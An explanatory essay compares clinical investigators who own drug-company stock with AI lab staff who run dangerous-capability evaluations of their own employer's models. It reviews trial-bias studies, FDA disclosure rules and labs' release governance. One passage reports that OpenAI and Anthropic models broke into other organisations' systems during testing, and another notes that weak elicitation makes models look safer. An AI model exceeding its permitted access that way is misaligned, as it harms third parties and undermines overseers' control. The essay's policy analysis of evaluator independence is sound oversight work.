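# Does the Case of Clinical Investigators Who Own Company Stock Apply to AI Lab Staff Who Evaluate Their Own Models?

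## What is being compared, and why would anyone compare it?

Before releasing a new AI model, a company usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could automate AI research. Most of the people who run and interpret these evaluations work for the company that built the model, and many of them own part of that company.

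Doctors who test a drug while holding stock in its maker are an older example of this arrangement. The comparison suggests a simple argument that people who profit from a product judge it too kindly, so AI staff who hold equity will judge their own models too kindly. Medical researchers have studied the first claim, which is about people in general. The conclusion about AI staff follows only if whatever lets a financial interest bias results in drug trials is also present in AI evaluations.

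The National Academies' 2009 *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by an Institute of Medicine committee, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. In a drug trial, the primary interests are sound research and the welfare of patients. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to colleagues. The committee explained that policies focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it corrupts more. Under this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never sways anyone's judgment, so identifying one is not the accusation it sounds like in ordinary speech. The committee also cited research suggesting that people can be influenced without noticing it, so a person's sincere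 belief that they would not be affected is weak evidence that they won't be.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs may be sold in the United States. Its disclosure rule, the eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), defines the other medical terms. The sponsor is the party that supports a trial, usually the maker of the product. A clinical investigator is a researcher who takes a direct part in treating or evaluating the patients, often a hospital or university doctor who doesn't work for the maker. Equity means shares, options or other claims whose value depends on the value of the company. The FDA regards an investigator's equity in the sponsor as significant above $50,000 if the sponsor's shares trade publicly, and at any amount if they do not. The clinical investigator's counterpart in AI is the lab evaluator, an AI company employee who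 tests the company's own models for danger or judges what the tests mean.

### A drug trial, from protocol to approval

A randomised trial starts from a protocol, a document that states in advance the trial's purpose and how it will run. In a company's trial, the sponsor usually writes the protocol, and a research ethics committee has to approve it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover. The items are a guide to reporting a trial's design rather than choosing it, and they roughly follow the order in which a trial happens.

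One early choice is the endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds or fails. Hróbjartsson and colleagues break it into four parts: the variable (such as systolic blood pressure), how it is expressed for each patient (such as change from the start of the trial), how patients' results are combined (such as a median or a proportion), and when it is measured. An investigator who has written down all four beforehand cannot quietly switch to whichever version gave the best result.

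The trial's organisers then randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment. The staff who enrol patients should not see the random sequence, because a doctor who knew that the next patient would get the drug could hold back a frail one. The organisers therefore keep the sequence in a central computer or in numbered, opaque, sealed containers. After assignment, patients, carers, outcome assessors and data analysts may also be blinded, meaning that they don't know who received which treatment. The analysts follow a statistical plan that sets which patients to include and how to handle missing data. In many trials, a data monitoring committee also reviews interim results, and the protocol's writers must disclose whether that committee is independent of the sponsor.

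All this limits the investigator's freedom but doesn't remove it. The National Academies committee listed the decisions that remain: whether a patient is eligible, whether to attribute a bad event to the drug, which statistical analyses to use, and how to report the results. Investigators make many of these decisions without anyone else seeing them.

Finally, the FDA reviews the data. If an investigator's finances raise a serious question, the eCFR rule allows the agency to audit that investigator's data, request further analyses or new independent studies, or refuse to rely on the trial.

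### An AI evaluation, from model to release

Drug sponsors in the major markets work to a common standard of conduct, the Guideline for Good Clinical Practice. ICH (2025), a council of regulators and industry bodies, revised it in January 2025 and supplemented it in June 2026. AI companies each write their own framework. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Two of the leading developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have published enough for readers to follow the process from start to finish.

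Staff first choose which version of the model to test, and this choice affects what the test measures. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model both as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Testing Fable 5 measures the model and its safeguards together, while testing Mythos 5 comes closer to measuring what the model itself can do.

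Evaluators also do elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Low effort makes a model look safer than it is. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step before answering. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Lab evaluators largely decide for themselves how much effort to put in, and low effort is not obvious from the score.

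*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician with experience of clinical trials, describes a typical test. A team of three to ten specialists tries to get the model to show a particular ability, then compares the result with what a search engine or a human could provide.

Experts turn such results into a finding by judging them against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. A model meets another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if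 AI progress doubles its pace and automation is probably the reason. No single score shows whether a model has met either threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and in February 2026 it wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold for AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows that insiders can report a finding that obliges their employer to add safeguards, though one case cannot show how often they do. Based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security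 flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

The report and the release decision come last. At Anthropic, the company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that elects part of the board, normally hear of the decision afterwards. Both have to approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already create. Anthropic publishes a redacted version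 of the report. According to GovAI, the company promised in the first version of the policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold now mainly informs the executives' decision instead of triggering a rule, as it once did.

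OpenAI divides the work a little differently. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that the Financial Times had described the team that assesses catastrophic risks as disbanded in July, but that OpenAI says the team remains.

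In a drug trial, the investigator who sees the patients, the sponsor who pays and the official who grants approval usually work for three different employers, while the people in the equivalent roles in an AI evaluation usually work for the same one. US drug law calls someone who both initiates and conducts a trial a sponsor-investigator, but under the definition in FindLaw's *Definitions and interpretations* (2025), only an individual can be one, and that person has the duties of both sponsor and investigator.

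### Who makes the comparison

Most published comparisons between AI labs and drug companies start from the lack of a regulator for AI. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, pointed out that drug companies do not get the final say on whether their trial results are good enough for approval, and called for licensed verifiers from outside the labs. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, make nearly the same point about drug firms approving their own drugs. All five have posts at Forum AI, which builds the kind of independent evaluations they call for, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

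In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) explain in more detail why companies' own tests miss problems. They argue that companies that want to launch design tests to confirm that a model is ready instead of looking for failures. Internal testers, who are mostly adult technical professionals, overlook what might go wrong for a child or an impaired older person. And testing before release cannot detect harm that builds over months of use. Only the first of these causes concerns incentives, and the precedent they take from medicine is the monitoring of drugs after approval, which differs considerably from the case of investigators who own stock.

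The comparison has also reached the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed in June provided for much less. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) put the review period at 30 days, down from as many as 90 in an earlier version. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, rejected the label "FDA for AI" and said the order ruled out new licensing, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on the conservative site NewsBusters.

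The physician's essay, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, is more detailed than any of these. It lists the parties to drug development next to their AI counterparts, and the AI entry is "Not a standard" for ethics committees, safety boards, independent auditors and the doctor responsible at each site. The author roughly estimates that safety and quality work accounts for 50 to 90 per cent of research spending on drugs and a low single-digit percentage in AI. The author also recognises that the comparison is limited, because drug trials protect the person who takes the drug and offer no method for dealing with someone who uses a product to harm others, which is the subject of many dangerous-capability evaluations.

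The physician would borrow the statistics. If nobody succeeds in *n* independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 teams tried to draw a dangerous ability out of a model and all failed, we could be fairly sure that fewer than one such team in 1,000 would succeed. The author remarks in passing that such figures would be far more reliable than the word of lab employees with "obvious conflicts of interest".

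These arguments are about companies. A drug's maker wants approval whether or not any employee owns stock, and the natural remedy is to have an outside body make the final decision. An investigator who owns shares raises a separate concern about personal incentives, which has different remedies, such as paying evaluators in cash. Either concern could be justified without the other, since a lab whose evaluators owned no stock would still want to release its models, and an evaluator with a large holding might bias a finding even under a strict regulator.

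Anthropic comes closer to the personal version in its rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's drafting procedure does not set this condition for the staff who write the reports. This may be an inconsistency, or the company may be relying on outsiders for the independence that employees cannot supply. Either way, it accepts that a financial interest is a reason to discount someone's assessment.

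### Four conditions for bias

It makes sense to test this analogy one factor at a time, because two settings can look alike and still differ in the one respect that matters. Most of the factors come from the National Academies committee, which judged the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm would follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how widely the consequences spread, and how accountable the person is to others.

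Whether bias gets into a result depends on four conditions. The person must have something to gain or lose by the outcome. They must also have some discretion, since a stake cannot bias a measurement that leaves nothing to decide. Their judgment must influence the result. The committee noted that a principal investigator can shape a whole trial, while a laboratory technician has much less scope. Finally, the outside check must be weak, because a strong one would catch the bias and correct it.

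The FDA reasons in much the same way. Under the eCFR rule, it may consider the size and nature of an investigator's interest, including how much its value would rise if the product were approved, and it takes the trial's design into account. Using several investigators, most of them without a stake, may protect the trial well enough from bias, as may blinding, an objective endpoint, or having someone else take the measurements. An investigator with a very large holding of the sponsor's stock might therefore do little damage in a blinded trial whose endpoint is death from any cause, while one with a modest holding might do more in a trial where he alone decides whether a patient has improved.

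The analogy with AI holds to the extent that lab evaluators meet each of the four conditions, and they may meet some better than others. For example, they might own large stakes whose value hardly changes with any single finding, or have wide discretion over a test but little say in the model's release. Meeting all four conditions would not prove that any evaluator had skewed a result, only that the circumstances that worry people in medicine were present. How much those circumstances should worry anyone depends on the first half of the original argument, about people and money, and the evidence for that half comes from trials whose investigators owned stock.

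## What does medical research show about investigators who own stock?

Most studies of money and trial results count stock, consulting fees, paid travel and salaries together as "financial ties". *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) separated stock from the rest and is the main evidence about stock itself.

### Stock on its own

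The researchers collected 509 randomised trials published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2013 and September 2015. Each trial had a yes-or-no primary outcome, such as whether a patient survived or had a heart attack. They called a trial favourable if the treatment beat the control on that outcome by a statistically significant margin. They recorded the results without knowing who had paid for the trials, then recorded the trial authors' interests without looking at the results.

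In 81 trials, at least one author declared stock in the company that funded the work. Of these, 61 (75 per cent) were favourable, compared with 172 (40 per cent) of the other 428.

The usual way to express such a gap is an odds ratio. The odds of a favourable result are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones. The odds were 61/20, or 3.05, for trials with stock-owning authors and 172/256, or 0.67, for the others. The odds ratio is therefore 4.54, where 1 would mean no difference.

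Trials with stock-owning authors also differ in other ways, above all in who pays for them. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado therefore used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with a favourable result when the other factors were held fixed. Besides stock, they included grants, personal fees, patents, employment and the source of funding. The odds ratio for stock fell to 3.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.59 to 7.86). No other factor was still clearly associated with the results, including company funding, which had an odds ratio of 1.02.

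An odds ratio of 3.53 multiplies the odds of a favourable result by 3.53, not its probability. If a trial has a 50 per cent chance of a favourable result, its odds are 1. Multiplying them by 3.53 raises the probability to about 78 per cent (3.53/4.53). A 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1/9, would rise to about 28 per cent. The confidence interval is wide, and at its ends the 50 per cent chance would become 61 or 89 per cent.

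### Salary or shares?

Lab evaluators who hold equity also draw a salary from the same company, so it would be useful to know which of the two matters more. The Swedish data don't settle this. Before adjustment, trials with an author who worked for the funder had 2.86 times the odds of a favourable result. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.79, but the interval of 0.32 to 1.96 is too wide to show that a salary is harmless and only shares do damage.

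The effects of employment and stock ownership can't be reliably separated here because the two so often occur together. Companies commonly give their employees stock, and both kinds of author appear almost entirely in company-funded trials. Of those 148 trials, 113 had an employee among the authors and 74 had a stock owner. A regression has to separate the two factors using the few trials that have one without the other, so its estimates are imprecise. The interval for employment is consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds to a near doubling. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advised caution about the adjusted figures for this reason.

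A simpler check is to look only at the company-funded trials, half of which had a stock-owning author. Between 54 and 61 of the 74 trials with a stock owner were favourable (73 to 82 per cent), against 32 to 39 of the 74 without one (43 to 53 per cent). These figures are ranges because seven of the 81 trials with stock owners had mixed funding, and the published counts don't show how many of those seven were favourable. The difference between company and public funding therefore doesn't fully explain the link with stock, though other differences between the trials, such as which drugs they tested, still could.

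The researchers also counted all stock-owning authors equally, whether a chief investigator with a fortune in shares or a company statistician with a few options. They did not ask whether these authors had the discretion to change the result, and they relied on what authors chose to declare.

### Ties of every kind

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, searched more thoroughly for financial ties but did not separate stock from other ties. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials from 2013 and looked for any personal payment from the drug's maker to the principal investigators, whom they defined as the first and last authors. They read the disclosures and searched the investigators' other papers, Google, a database of payments to doctors and US patent records. They found that 34 investigators had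 ties they could have declared in the paper but did not.

At least one principal investigator had a financial tie in 103 of the 136 positive trials and in 29 of the 59 negative ones. After adjustment for funding source, the odds ratio was 3.57 (confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). It fell only slightly, to 3.37, when Ahn and colleagues also adjusted for the trial's phase, size, comparator, blinding and several other features.

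Some later accounts misreport these numbers. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) gives 103 and 29 as counts of investigators, but they are counts of trials. TCTMD's news report *Conflicting Results* described a threefold higher likelihood of a positive result, which mistakes odds for probability. By the original counts, 78 per cent of trials with a tie were positive, compared with 52 per cent of those without.

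Only 41 of the 397 investigators held stock, while 156 had taken consulting or advisory fees, so the result mostly concerns people paid in cash. This makes the two 2017 studies hard to combine, because in the Swedish data personal fees had no link with results after adjustment (0.89). Both studies suggest that financial ties and favourable results go together, but the type of tie differs between them.

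### Studies that found no link

The most direct contrary evidence is Ashish Aneja and colleagues' study of 550 major cardiovascular trials from the same three journals, described in Cardiovascular News' *Self-declared financial conflicts of interest do not seem to affect results*. Results were favourable in 60.5 per cent of trials whose authors declared a financial conflict and 59.5 per cent of the others. The two groups still did not differ after the researchers adjusted for funding and other features, and the share of favourable results was similar for each type of interest, including stock.

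Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that under-reporting may explain the disagreement. Aneja's trials date from 2000 to 2008, before medical editors introduced a standard disclosure form, so some stock owners may have been counted as having no conflicts, which would shrink a real difference. But disclosure would have had to be almost unrelated to who held stock to erase a difference as large as 75 against 40 per cent, which seems unlikely. Aneja's team also counted authors who had only research funding as unconflicted. That might have narrowed the gap, but it would not explain why stock owners' trials had similar results to everyone else's.

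Other researchers in the same specialty got the opposite result. Riaz, Khan and colleagues (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Trials*, found that 25 of 114 trials had an investigator with a stake in industry, and only two of those 25 were unfavourable. This raw count is not adjusted for funding, and favourable results were common in their sample anyway. Of the 66 trials in which at least half the investigators had some conflict, 54 were favourable.

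Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewed 178 hand surgery trials. The primary outcome was favourable in 25 of the 63 trials with a declared conflict (40 per cent) and in 43 of the 115 without one (37 per cent). Those counts give an odds ratio of about 1.1, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.1, so a link as strong as the one Ahn found is unlikely in this field. But 102 of the trials had no funding, and Guimarães and colleagues counted conflicts of every kind. *Funding has no effect on clinical outcomes of total joint arthroplasty*, a review of 87 studies of newer joint replacement technology, also reports no effect, but it too covers industry money in general.

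*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* (Elsolh, Tham and colleagues, 2022) examined whether researchers comparing bowel disease treatments had received more money from the maker of the drug their study favoured. It covered 21 non-randomised studies that compared patients on one drug with similar patients on another. Nine favoured a particular drug. Payments to authors averaged about $9,200 from the maker of the favoured drug and $5,400 from its competitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Some authors had taken money from both companies.

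Yet 84 of 143 authors had industry ties in studies that found a significant difference between drugs, compared with 32 of 140 in studies that found none. If payments had produced these results, the results should have favored the higher-paying company more often. Authors with industry ties may work on larger studies, which detect differences more easily, but that is a guess. None of the 283 authors had received equity, so the study cannot show whether stock influences authors differently from fees. It might, because a shareholder in one company has a reason to prefer it to a rival, while a consultant can take fees from both and remain indifferent.

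### Why owners' trials might succeed more often

Even where the link is real, bias is only one possible cause. An owner might design or analyse a trial in a way that favours the drug. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado mention several methods, such as converting a graded outcome into a yes-or-no one, which lets the analyst choose a convenient cut-off. Investigators could also change the endpoint or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. If disappointing trials go unpublished, the published record will be too favourable even if every published trial is honest. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 National Institutes of Health scientists in which 15.5 per cent said they had changed a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. Such pressure isn't the same as the incentive from owning shares, but the survey does show that some researchers make these changes.

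A second possibility is that companies fund trials of drugs that are more likely to succeed. A company has usually seen encouraging results before it pays for a large trial, and it may assign its stock-owning staff to the drugs it trusts most. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado point out that company-funded trials in leading journals may also be the first major tests of a new treatment, and that early positive trials tend to show larger effects than later ones. A company can also make a positive result more likely by testing its drug against a weak competitor.

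The causation might even run the other way. A specialist who has followed a drug for years may buy shares because she expects it to work, or may hold them because she helped invent it. Her ownership would then predict success even if she did nothing to influence the results.

Statisticians call this problem confounding, which means that a third factor, here the drug's real merit, affects both who owns stock and how the trial turns out. Regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured, and they can't measure a drug's true merit before the trials are done. Of these explanations, only biased conduct or reporting would carry over to lab evaluators, because choosing good products or investing shrewdly does not make anyone a worse judge.

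### Comparing trials of the same drug

A better design holds the drug constant and varies who has an interest in it. Researchers have done this for company funding, where the raw figures are as striking as those for stock. The 2003 review *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* found that company-sponsored studies had about four times the odds of favouring the sponsor's product (4.05, with an interval from 2.98 to 5.51). None of the 13 studies that examined methods found that the industry's research was of poorer quality. The reviewers suspected that badly chosen comparators and unpublished failures explained the difference in outcomes.

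The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested such explanations on antidepressants and antipsychotics, which different sponsors had often tested against the same competitors. For example, Wyeth's Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Over all the trials, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own maker was involved than when it faced the same competitors without its maker's involvement, a gap that the drug's merit cannot explain.

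Most of the gap came from which trials were published. The gap shrank considerably when Oostrom added unpublished trials, while differences in dose, trial length and patients' characteristics explained little of it. It was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose worse comparators, so some of the raw link between sponsorship and success reflects those choices.

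Researchers disagree about how much unpublished trials contribute to the more positive results of industry trials. HealthDay reported on a comparison of 226 industry trials with 226 sponsored by the National Institutes of Health, in which the industry trials had 3.9 times the odds of a positive result. The researchers who made the comparison thought unpublished trials had little to do with the difference. But comparing two groups of sponsors doesn't show whether they were testing equally promising treatments, a problem Oostrom's design avoids.

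Another way to reduce confounding is to compare trials within the same meta-analysis, a statistical summary of trials that address much the same question. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials. It reported the results as a ratio, where a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the treatment's effect. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which shows no clear exaggeration. In the studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial, the ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12 per cent. In those that assessed funding alone, it was 1.06.

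*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project, which has a preliminary figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from one part of its data. These are company-level results, but the difference between funding alone and funding with influence is what one would expect if an interest does harm mainly when whoever holds it has discretion.

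The 12 per cent exaggeration and the odds ratio of 3.53 measure different things, and a small bias can produce a large odds ratio. Suppose a drug cuts the odds of death by a fifth, so that the odds with the drug are 0.80 times those without it, and a trial is just large enough to have a 50 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If bias moves the expected estimate from 0.80 to 0.70, that chance rises to about 87 per cent. In a smaller trial of a drug that halves the odds, the same proportional bias raises the chance from 50 to only about 64 per cent.

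The effect of a slight bias therefore depends on how close the result is to the line and how precisely the trial measures it. The same would be true for an evaluator judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Leaning slightly towards "no" wouldn't change the finding for a model far below the threshold, but it could for one close to it.

### What would settle the question for stock

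No study since 2017 seems to have tested stock separately from other ties in this way. In *Financial conflicts of interest and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues planned to use comparisons within meta-analyses to analyse authors' own interests apart from industry funding, but to group those interests together. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Phase III Randomized Controlled Trials*, Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte (2024) recorded stock as its own category in 25 trials of cancer immunotherapy. They mainly aimed to measure how common ties were, and found ties for 528 of 656 author entries.

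Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign shares to investigators at random, which would be the cleanest experiment. Researchers could instead compare trials that test the same drug against the same competitor, some run by investigators who own stock and some by investigators who don't. They would need to start from registered trials, so that they include failed trials that were never published, and record how much stock each investigator held, when they acquired it and what they did in the trial. They would also need enough employees who own no stock, and enough outside investigators who do, to separate the effect of owning stock from the effect of earning a salary from the company.

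Researchers could also look for bias within large trials, many of which run at dozens of hospitals under one protocol. If some of the local investigators own stock in the drug's maker and others don't, researchers could compare the drug's apparent benefit at the two sets of sites. Owning stock doesn't change how well a drug works, so if the patients were similar, a consistent difference would point towards biased enrolment or assessment. The comparison would miss any bias in the protocol or the final analysis, which all the sites share.

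Without evidence of this kind, stock ownership is a good reason to examine a trial more closely, but nobody can say how much to discount its result. Any estimate of how much equity biases AI evaluations has the same uncertainty if it is based on the medical figures.

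## Are lab evaluators more like outside investigators or like the drug company's own employees?

In a drug trial, an investigator who owns stock in the drug's maker may be a hospital doctor or a scientist employed by the maker. The FDA requires the maker to report the doctor's shares but not the scientist's. AI lab evaluators are also employees of the company whose product they test, so the FDA's reasons for treating the doctor and the scientist differently help show which medical precedent fits them.

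### What the FDA wants to know about outsiders

The FDA's disclosure rule is Part 54 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR text in force in June 2026 shows no amendment later than January 1999, a month before the rule took effect. A company that applies to sell a drug must list the investigators who treated or evaluated patients in the main trials behind its application. For each outside investigator, it must either certify that there is nothing to report or disclose any of these interests:

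- pay for the study whose value could depend on the result
- a stake in the product itself, such as a patent
- significant equity in the sponsor
- other payments from the sponsor above $25,000, such as consulting fees or laboratory equipment, not counting the cost of running trials

The company must also describe what it did to limit bias. According to the FDA's 2013 guidance, the dollar limits apply to the combined interests of the investigator, spouse and dependent children, from the start of the study until a year after it ends.

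The $50,000 limit for listed shares replaced an earlier proposal to count only holdings above 5 per cent of the company. In its 1998 explanation of the eCFR rule, the FDA conceded that 5 per cent was unrealistically high for many corporations. Under that threshold, an investigator could have held up to $500 million in stock in a $10 billion company without reporting it.

The FDA seems to have cared more about unlisted equity, which is reportable at any value, than about listed shares. A later amendment, *Financial Disclosures by a Clinical Investigator* (1998), excused companies from collecting details of listed shares for studies that had already finished, but kept the requirement for unlisted equity, which the agency counted among its "most critical" information.

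An investigator must also declare any shares she receives as pay for the study, whatever their value and even if the company is listed, because the rule counts them as pay that depends on the result. A doctor whom the sponsor paid with $5,000 of its stock would have to declare it, though she would not have to declare $40,000 of the same stock if she bought it on the market. Many lab evaluators receive equity as part of their pay, so if the rule applied to them as outsiders, the $50,000 limit would probably not exempt them.

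The FDA may audit an investigator's data or refuse to rely on a trial, but it does not forbid any holding. When one commenter proposed banning equity above $25,000, the agency replied that trials run by patent holders or by investigators whom the sponsor had paid in equity had produced useful treatments. The agency also usually treats details of equity as private, so readers of the published trial may never see them.

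The rule has worked less well than its wording suggests. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Investigators' Financial Information* (2009) examined all 118 marketing applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2007. Only 206 of the 29,691 investigators listed on the forms, less than 1 per cent, disclosed a financial interest. But 42 per cent of the applications lacked some of the financial information, in many cases because the company had used a permitted exemption for information it could not obtain. In 31 per cent, FDA reviewers left no record of having looked at the information. In a fifth of the applications where investigators had disclosed an interest, neither the agency nor the sponsor acted on it.

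The HHS Office of Inspector General wanted companies to submit the information before trials began, while the design could still be changed. The FDA disagreed, and the office still listed its recommendation as unimplemented ahead of an update due in July 2025. Disclosures remain uncommon. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2025), the FDA expected about 71 disclosure statements a year, compared with 712 certifications that there was nothing to report.

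### Why the sponsor's employees are exempt

If an investigator works for the sponsor, the company only has to mark that person as an employee on the list. It doesn't have to report the employee's shares, options or bonuses, or keep records of them for the FDA. Company staff who design the trial or analyse its data don't appear on the list, because the rule covers only people who treat or evaluate patients.

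BioWorld reported that the original 1994 proposal would cover independent investigators, mostly academics or staff of contract research firms, and exempt full-time company employees. Most people who commented on the exemption supported it. Others objected that an employee's promotion or dismissal could depend on whether the drug won approval, or argued that employees should report equity above the same limit as everyone else.

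In its 1998 explanation of the eCFR rule, the FDA said it gives data from employees "maximum scrutiny" because it can assume that they have significant financial interests in the outcome, often including stock options. If reviewers already assume these interests, a form confirming them adds little. The agency then extended the exemption from disclosure to part-time employees, who may have the same incentives. Its 2013 guidance goes further and lists a doctor whose husband works for the sponsor as an employee, with nothing more to disclose.

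This reasoning has two weaknesses. The assumption is only that a stake exists, whatever its size, so a junior company doctor with $10,000 in options gets the same label as a medical director with $10 million. The rule also doesn't define maximum scrutiny. The Inspector General's findings give some reason to doubt how closely reviewers looked at investigators' finances in general, but the inspectors excluded employees from their count of disclosed interests and did not test how the agency handled employees' data.

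### Which of them a lab evaluator resembles

As an employee, a lab evaluator is clearly more like the drug company's own staff than an outside investigator. She works for the company that built the model and may be paid partly in its equity. A hospital doctor's hidden shares mislead patients and journal readers because they assume the doctor has no reason to prefer either result. An OpenAI employee's stake in OpenAI would not mislead readers this way, because anyone who reads her findings can see who employs her.

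The cases that made investigators' finances a public issue in medicine involved people who were expected to be independent. The HHS Office of Inspector General mentions a teenager who died during an experimental treatment in 1999, and an investigation later found that many of the trial's investigators had financial interests in its sponsor. It also cites a trial of a spinal device in which researchers at about half the sites had a financial interest in the company. Part of the harm in such cases is a breach of trust, and someone who never claimed to be independent doesn't cause that part.

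The risk of bias carries over to lab evaluators. The FDA exempted employees from disclosure because it took their financial interest for granted, and that interest is a reason to worry more about their judgment than about an outsider's. The medical evidence may also fit lab evaluators better than the phrase "clinical investigators" suggests, because many of the stock owners in Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's study were probably company staff. Most of the company-funded trials they studied had an employee among the authors, and outside investigators rarely disclose an interest to the FDA. However, the study could not separate the effect of the stock owners' shares from that of their salaries.

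A lab evaluator is employed like a drug company's own scientist, but she also does some of the work of outside investigators and FDA reviewers. In a typical drug trial, the sponsor designs the study, outside investigators treat the patients and collect the data, and the FDA judges the evidence. A lab evaluator may choose the test, run it, score it and help judge whether the result meets a capability threshold. That gives her more discretion than most people in a trial have.

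### When the public relies on an employee's findings

Someone might object that this comparison is too lenient on AI companies. The companies publish safety findings partly so that customers, lawmakers and the public will accept their decisions to release models, and outsiders usually can't repeat the tests with the same access. The public therefore depends on lab evaluators much as it depends on clinical investigators, and it should not matter that nobody called the evaluators independent.

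The reply is right about dependence. A drug company may also announce its trial results in glowing terms, but it can't sell the drug unless an agency reviews the evidence and approves it. When an AI company's executives release a model based on their own staff's assessment, the staff's findings serve as both the company's application and the agency's review.

Lab evaluators are not necessarily comparable to outside investigators. They would be if a company presented them as neutral, for example by calling its safety team independent while paying the team in equity. At least one company looks to outside reviewers for neutrality instead. Anthropic bans financial interests for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports but not for the employees who write them. Similarly, the FDA expects a sponsor's staff to have a stake in the company and asks outside investigators to declare any stake they have.

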